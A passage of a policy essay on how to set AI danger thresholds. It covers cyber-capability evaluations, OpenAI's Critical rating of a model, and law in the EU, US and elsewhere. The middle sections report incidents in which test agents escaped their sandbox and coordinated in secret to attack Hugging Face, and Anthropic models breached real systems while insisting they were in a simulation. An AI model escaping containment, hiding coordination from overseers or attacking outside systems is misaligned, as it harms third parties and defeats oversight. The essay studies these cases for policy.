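Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Succeeding in 3 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and succeeding in 6 of 10 with a rate of 26% to 88%. The change from no completions to several is much more convincing. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

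AISI had received a later version of Mythos Preview, so the model's result improved without Anthropic releasing a new model. A company that rates a model only once, early on, may end up relying on a rating for a version it no longer uses.

Newer models have continued the trend on other tests. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, has a set of ten long attack scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, solved six of them at least once, and its successor Astra solved nine. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%. Downloadable models are some way behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the best one it tested, typically stalled at about step 11 of The Last Ones.

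A cyber range that a model has completed is still an easier target than a well-run company's network. In the range, the attacker starts with a foothold in the network, nobody is defending against the attack, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI says its results don't show how these abilities would work against defended systems.

### Why a score needs a budget

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and the number of tokens they may use limits how long they can work on a problem. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a cyber range, and expects models would do better with more.

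AISI allows only 2.5 million for its shorter tasks, a fortieth as much. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability under this limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length. On one of the six longest tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes failed within the limit but succeeded every time without it, although its underlying ability was the same.

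The number of attempts matters too. A model that takes over a network in 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

In a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. Prices also affect how many attempts an attacker can afford. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though DeepSeek's model is considerably weaker.

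A threshold such as "can take over a simulated company network" is incomplete because two testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one allowed it more tokens or attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* avoids this problem by fixing the amount of computing in its proposed cyber threshold. But a fixed number of tokens will become outdated as prices fall, so it would be better to base the budget on what a serious attacker could afford and revise it regularly.

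### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI's framework sets no such budget for its Critical cyber level, which is for models that can break into many hardened systems unaided or devise novel attacks on them. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent that carries out tasks by itself.

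The precautions used considerable computing power and delayed training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it covered. The company also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because other models had carried out a break-in in July.

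On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It was the first Critical rating the company had given. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but this was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, and while taking it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

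The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra could read the software's source code and use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against that version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

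Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI doesn't say how many hardened systems count as "many", so whether this is enough is a matter of judgement. OpenAI presents the rating as a finding, not a precaution.

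The evidence for it comes from a browser, an operating system and Irregular's partial successes. It is easier to defend as a precaution than as a finding, because OpenAI treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September anyway, with restrictions. Ordinary users could have it review code for security problems but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

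### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into working attacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test would score them. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

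OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol, and gives no cyber rating for that model. Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol High, one level below Critical. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

Several aspects of the test setup made the attack possible. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared server that supplied software packages, and they broke through it to the internet. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks and switched off the filters it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. The systems that monitor models' written reasoning were not running on these tests either. OpenAI later found that this monitoring would have alerted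 its security team more than a day before the breach.

The tasks also contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that could not solve its task but had a very large computing budget had little to do except look for a way around the task.

OpenAI also built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, even though these don't remove any of the model's abilities.

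Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, during training, and that an internal team noticed such access in late May. A threshold based on observed effects, such as "stop if an agent leaves its test environment", could have applied about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Effects-based thresholds can apply before a catastrophe if they also count near misses.

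### Four cases at Anthropic and one at AISI

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records, and in September it assessed four incidents in which its models had entered real systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag tests, where a model searches for hidden text, from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the text, and the cyber safeguards used on released models were off.

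| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the system was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 systems installed it | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
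| Internal research model | Broke into one company's systems after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually accepted them and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic's assessment doesn't give these models formal cyber ratings, but it describes the internal model as roughly equal to Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 was not the strongest model of its time, since it passed 48.6% of AISI's expert-level tasks while GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%.

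The attacks needed little skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the models relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, rather than complex flaws. In that July report, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up. By September it had come to blame the models too, for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

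Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the incidents with altered evidence. When it added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. When it added clearer signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. So what a model is told can change how likely harm is, but how much it does so depends on the model's propensities.

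AISI had an incident of its own in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, it had given agents internet access and disabled some safety filters so that the agents would work more like real attackers. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by Sol, as quoted by Cyber Daily. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but, according to OpenAI (2026), did not explain how they could use the open internet.

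### If a model below the top level did the damage

The internal model behind the Hugging Face attack may have been at least as capable as a Critical model. OpenAI initially described it as more capable than Sol. Its agents found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack across two companies' systems, which resembles the Critical level's description of novel attacks. Hundreds of agents working together may also have managed more than any one of them could in an ordinary test. But OpenAI had not designated the internal model Critical when the attack took place, because Astra was the first model to receive that designation.

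Either possibility is a problem for a threshold based only on capability. If the model was below Critical, models that don't trigger the strictest safeguards can cause serious harm. If it had reached Critical, OpenAI was running it before anyone had established that. The Critical level requires safeguards during development, but a developer has to test a model to learn its level. Testing its full ability means removing some of its safeguards, so the test can be the most dangerous setting the model is ever in.

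Anthropic's cases are harder still to cover with a capability threshold. Any threshold low enough to include a model that can exploit a weak password would include many models, most of them harmless in ordinary use. A simple check that the test network was closed would have done far more to prevent these cases. At OpenAI, the network was supposed to be closed, and the models got out because they could find unknown flaws. Capability matters more when the surroundings are secure, because a weak model can't break out of them.

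A higher rating does not always mean more dangerous behaviour, either. OpenAI gave both Sol and Astra very difficult tasks, along with tempting chances to attack the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, AISI reported in a September post that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differed, so Astra's good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

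OpenAI has since changed its rules in line with these lessons. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, and all tool use by Astra. The new rules combine a capability threshold below Critical with a condition about the setting. OpenAI also plans to revise its framework to better reflect the environments in which its models work.

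### How much cybercrime comes from AI

The test incidents are weak evidence about crime, since nobody intended them. Public evidence on deliberate attacks is mostly individual cases. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* in November 2025 that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. At that time, no model had completed AISI's 32-step range. Human attackers can choose easier targets and take over when a model gets stuck, so a model may contribute to serious harm before it can complete a simulated attack alone.

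Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and fraud. These cases show that criminals use the models, but not how much cybercrime involves AI. A company knows only about the misuse it detects on its own service, and it can't monitor people who run a downloadable model on their own machines. Even a complete count of crimes involving AI would include some that the same people would have committed without it.

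There is good evidence that models' cyber ability has grown quickly and that they can harm real companies, but there isn't good evidence of how much total harm has increased. A threshold that required a measured rise in cybercrime would have missed all the incidents described here.

### What defenders do with the same ability

Defenders can use a model that finds flaws to fix them before attackers exploit them. In a two-week trial, AISI used several frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. OpenAI asked Astra to write reports on the flaws it had discovered and fixes for them, then informed the software's makers. Hugging Face's security staff used downloadable models to investigate the July attack.

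Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose a piece of software has 100 unknown flaws, and attackers without AI would find 5 of them in a year. A new model goes to defenders first, and they fix 80 flaws before attackers get something similar. If the attackers then find half of the remaining 20, they have 10 flaws, twice as many as they would have found without AI. If the defenders had fixed 95, the attackers would find only two or three, about half as many as without AI. The model has the same abilities in both cases, but attackers end up with more flaws in the first and fewer in the second.

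The head start may also be short. On AISI's tests, the leading downloadable models of 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

Restrictions on a powerful model can shorten that head start. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work, especially at first. Keeping the model from attackers does less good if the same restrictions prevent defenders from fixing their software in time.

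## How does the law decide which AI is dangerous?

Companies can rewrite their own thresholds when these prove awkward. Legislators have less flexibility, because a court may have to decide whether someone broke the rule. Most legislators use criteria that are easy to count or list to decide which companies a law covers, and criteria closer to harm to decide what those companies must prevent or report.

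| Rule | Whom or what it covers | What it forbids or requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | Listed uses, such as hiring (context) | Checks before sale, plus some outright bans |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models as able as the most advanced (capability, presumed from compute) | Reducing risks of large-scale harm (effects) |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Computing used in training, and company revenue | A published plan against catastrophe, defined by deaths and damage (effects) |
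| US executive order, June 2026 | Results on classified cyber tests (capability) | Nothing compulsory on paper |
| US export directive, June 2026 | Two named Anthropic models | Access by foreign nationals without a licence (context) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Listed chemicals above set quantities, for inspection | Any toxic chemical held for a hostile purpose (context) |

### Two schemes inside the EU's AI Act

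The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats finished AI systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them. It classifies systems mostly by use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its purpose appears on a list that includes recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring and border control. A language model is therefore part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants, but not when it drafts the company newsletter.

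The law lists systems by their use, but it can exempt a listed system that is judged to pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only converts applications into a common format. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

The Act's outright bans also use a mixture of tests. The ban on employers using AI to infer employees' emotions depends on setting and purpose, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

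A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so the legislators classified these models by capability instead. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because measuring capabilities takes time, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities.

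A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of its weights times the number of tokens it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Llama 3.1's training compute was almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of California's, which is 10²⁶ operations. The model is now far behind the best ones, but the European presumption of systemic risk still applies to it. Its provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

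The opposite error worries me less on paper than it should worry a regulator in practice, because the definition of high-impact capabilities is relative.

A model's danger does not depend on how it compares with the most advanced models. If every leading model could help make a weapon, a model a year behind them might be able to as well, even though it would no longer match the most advanced.

The Commission can get around this by designating a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the model's size, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach measures exposure rather than ability, so it lets the Commission act on a mediocre model that many EU businesses depend on.

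Other compute figures have served narrower purposes. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lowered that threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, in an attempt to account for the kind of danger involved.

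The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine providers of those models since 2 August 2026. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start the same day, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Europe is therefore enforcing its rules on capable models before most of its rules on risky uses.

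### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets providers decide that and sets conditions on how they do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

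Signatories must define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must define the tiers by model capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Signatories then explain how they use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not simply go ahead.

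The condition about an unreached tier is useful in OpenAI's case. The company's cyber scale ends at Critical, the level it gave Astra, so that scale alone doesn't describe what a more dangerous model would look like. To satisfy the Code, OpenAI would need a further tier in whatever document it uses for compliance.

METR's sample framework (2025) defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and then gives a method for deciding when they become unacceptable. Potential harm determines which risks the framework covers, but routine assessments rely mostly on measured capabilities. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, except that the companies, not a regulator, decide how much risk is acceptable.

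### Counting operations in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the heaviest duties.

Such a developer must publish a framework that defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It must also report certain safety incidents. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that the framework must address risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This requirement matters because an internal model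 did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss

The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. California thereby settled the argument over baselines, at least for information. A company can defend its model by showing that the information is available in a library book, but not by showing that a rival's model also provides it.

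When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill's harm figure was 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, and it covered developers based on their spending on computing. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue figure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the harm figures for both states as more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

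Both laws define a catastrophe but let each company decide where to set the warning threshold. Two developers could both comply while choosing quite different abilities as the point at which 50 deaths become a material risk.

### What SB 53 catches

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because it would restrict all applications of frontier AI alike, according to Lawfare. SB 53 still selects models by compute and ignores their applications, but it imposes fewer requirements. ZwillGen lists the provisions that lawmakers dropped, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and a full shutdown capability. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that critics had called mandatory shutdown technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

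A crude trigger is easier to defend when its consequences are minor. If the count wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to write some extra documents. Under a law that required a licence, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market.

The reporting rules are a harder case. During the bill's passage, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Four kinds remain:

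1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported any death or injury from the Hugging Face break-in, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The first three categories therefore don't seem to apply. The fourth might, if secret messages between agents count as deceiving the developer, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise. An incident that told the public a great deal about the danger may thus fall outside a law written to collect evidence of danger. (Europe's Code is broader here. It sets a deadline of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity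 breach that involves a model.)

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine the law's first year in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, while public bodies get ways to check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after his veto.

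A year in, much of the law's design is unsettled. Singer and colleagues list choices that California has yet to get right, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think the state needs better capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. Even so, they consider the law a critical first step, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

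It is doubtful that SB 53 provides enough verification of what it trusts companies to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check them, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues' call for a stronger evaluation system suggests that the objection still holds.

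### Washington's two triggers

The federal government acted twice in June 2026, for different reasons. The first action was an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June in response to what an AI system could do. In April, Anthropic had announced that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws at a new level, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* identifies this as the trigger for the order.

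The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The results determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision after consulting other officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

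Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release the model to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

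This threshold depends only on capability, and it is narrow enough to exclude a model that is superb at biology but poor at hacking. Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train for them, but then nobody outside government can tell whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.

The second action came ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including foreign staff at American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

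The trigger here was a report that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites the Wall Street Journal's account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the risks were no different from those of models already on sale.

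The model's ability had not changed between its release and the directive. The government had raised its estimate of residual risk because a safeguard looked weaker, and Anthropic responded with a comparison to its rivals. There was no published rule for how weak a safeguard had to be or which baseline to use.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. His letter listed those partners. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Mythos became available again before Fable, even though it has fewer safeguards. That order makes sense only if officials were judging the users as well as the model.

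### Whether export law can carry the weight

Export law already contains a context-based threshold, since it depends on who receives a technology and where. But according to Lawfare, the Anthropic dispute was the first time officials had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It was unclear whether the controls applied to the weights, to dangerous content the model could produce, or to any use at all. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly says that laws about transferring sensitive technology now covered merely using a model.

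An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers two possible grounds for restricting AI models under export law. One is the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. This rule is hard to apply because a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The other is the official list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights to it, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The essay concludes that export law is a strained fit for AI models.

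Critics with very different politics reached similar views of the policy. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins as saying that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Another Just Security article says it is unclear why officials singled out Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

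The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy and the precedent. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then got approval for a broad release in July. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but didn't publish it. The think tank argues that without published criteria, a president could favour one company or political party over another without anyone knowing.

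That seems to me the weightiest objection to the federal approach.

The June directive may have rested on good evidence of a real weakness, but the companies learned of this threshold only when an official decided that Anthropic had crossed it.

Congress now has three bills that would create a public process for deciding which AI models are dangerous. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before public release.

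SAFE would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve or how much goes into developing them. None of the laws above has such a trigger, because they all classify a model at a given moment. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait.

Britain is at an earlier stage. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee begins its list of gaps with the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

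### Grades in China and hazard levels in America

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, recommends grading AI risks by the setting in which people apply a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. These criteria cover context, capability and exposure, respectively. The framework is guidance and doesn't by itself bind companies.

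China's binding rules on generative AI, from 2023, depend more on the audience. They apply to services offered to the public in China, and a service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an official filing. The rules don't cover a company that builds a powerful model and keeps it in-house. They suit a government worried about what the public reads, but are poorly suited to the danger of a model escaping during testing.

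*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, would create a single official scale of AI hazard levels. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months, and federal examiners based inside AI companies would check whether the safeguards matched the hazard level.

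The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Both consider more than the substance itself. A nuclear facility falls into category 1 if an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, category 2 if those consequences could spread across the site, and category 3 if they would stay local. Analysts determine the category from the kind and amount of radioactive material present, without counting safety systems that might contain a release. A large store of an isotope can therefore fall into a higher category than a small store of the same isotope.

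Biosafety levels also depend on what people do with a pathogen. American guidance recommends level 2 for handling ordinary clinical samples that contain HIV, and stricter level 3 practices for work with large volumes or concentrates of the virus.

An AI scale could use this structure and rate a model in a given setting before safeguards, but the expected harm would be harder to calculate. Physicists know how radioactive material disperses and what dose injures a person, so they can estimate the injury to expect from a given inventory. For AI, that estimate depends on the same kinds of guesses about attempts and success rates that made the $68 billion cyber estimate so fragile. The proposal's requirement to test the levels against real incidents is sensible for that reason, though there are almost no such incidents for biological weapons.

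### A list and a purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. This definition doesn't depend on knowing which chemicals are dangerous.

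Inspectors can't read intentions, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules:

| Schedule | Example | Main limit or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin | At most one tonne per country, for permitted purposes |
| 2: limited peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in ink and to make mustard gas | Declaration from 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
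| 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year |

Inspectors use the lists to decide where to look, but what is illegal depends on the purpose a chemical is meant for. Chlorine shows why the drafters wanted both. It is on no list, because water companies and factories everywhere use it. Investigators from the treaty's watchdog concluded that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. They could call it a chemical weapon without anyone amending a list. But routine declarations had never covered chlorine, so they could give no warning of the attack.

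There was a similar delay in listing the Novichok nerve agents. When attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the treaty's ban already applied, even though the family was not on the schedules. The treaty's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

The purpose test has also failed in the exceptions it allows, such as law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas based on powerful opioids into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Governments disagreed for years over whether the treaty allowed such agents. In 2021 its members decided that using them as aerosols for law enforcement was inconsistent with the treaty.

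A capability threshold for AI resembles a schedule of chemicals. An examiner can use it to decide where to look before anything has happened, but it misses whatever its drafters didn't foresee. A rule about purpose covers new methods from the first day but is usually enforced late. The treaty's phrase "types and quantities" is meant to reduce that delay, since a small ink maker with enough thiodiglycol for an arsenal would have to account for it even if it admits nothing. An examiner has much less evidence of purpose with a general-purpose model, because a single copy serves every purpose at once.

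### From lists of agents to expected outcomes in biology

American oversight of risky biological research started with a list of agents and has moved towards outcomes. In 2011 two research groups made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. The government responded in 2012 with a policy for research that others could misuse. A federally funded project needed extra review if it involved one of 15 listed agents, such as Ebola virus or anthrax, and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven effects, such as easier transmission or resistance to a vaccine.

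A laboratory could check the first condition in a minute. The policy covered further work like that on H5N1 but missed dangerous experiments with anything else. In 2018, for example, Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. Horsepox was not one of the 15 agents, and the work was privately funded outside the United States. Either fact would have put it outside the policy.

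In 2017 the health department added a framework based on outcomes. It covered projects that researchers could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. The framework was not limited to a list of viruses. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that it gave funding agencies no standard for judging what a researcher should reasonably have anticipated.

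A 2022 experiment at Boston University shows how the result of an outcome-based rule can depend on the baseline chosen. Researchers put the spike protein of the mild Omicron variant onto the original coronavirus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while the original virus killed all of them and Omicron killed none. The hybrid was therefore far deadlier than Omicron but slightly less deadly than the original, and the university relied on the comparison with the original. AI companies are divided over the same choice of baseline.

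A 2024 policy was meant to combine the two methods. It lengthened the list of agents, kept a set of worrying outcomes, and added a stricter category for pathogens with pandemic potential. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to pause federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research. His order defines this research by seven outcomes, together with the potential for significant consequences for society.

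Outcomes are a better guide than lists to what matters, because people fear a virus for the harm it can cause. But outcomes are harder to apply when making a decision, because scientists don't know how an experiment will turn out before they run it. AI developers have the same problem when they start training a model.

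## Which approach still works on a new kind of system?

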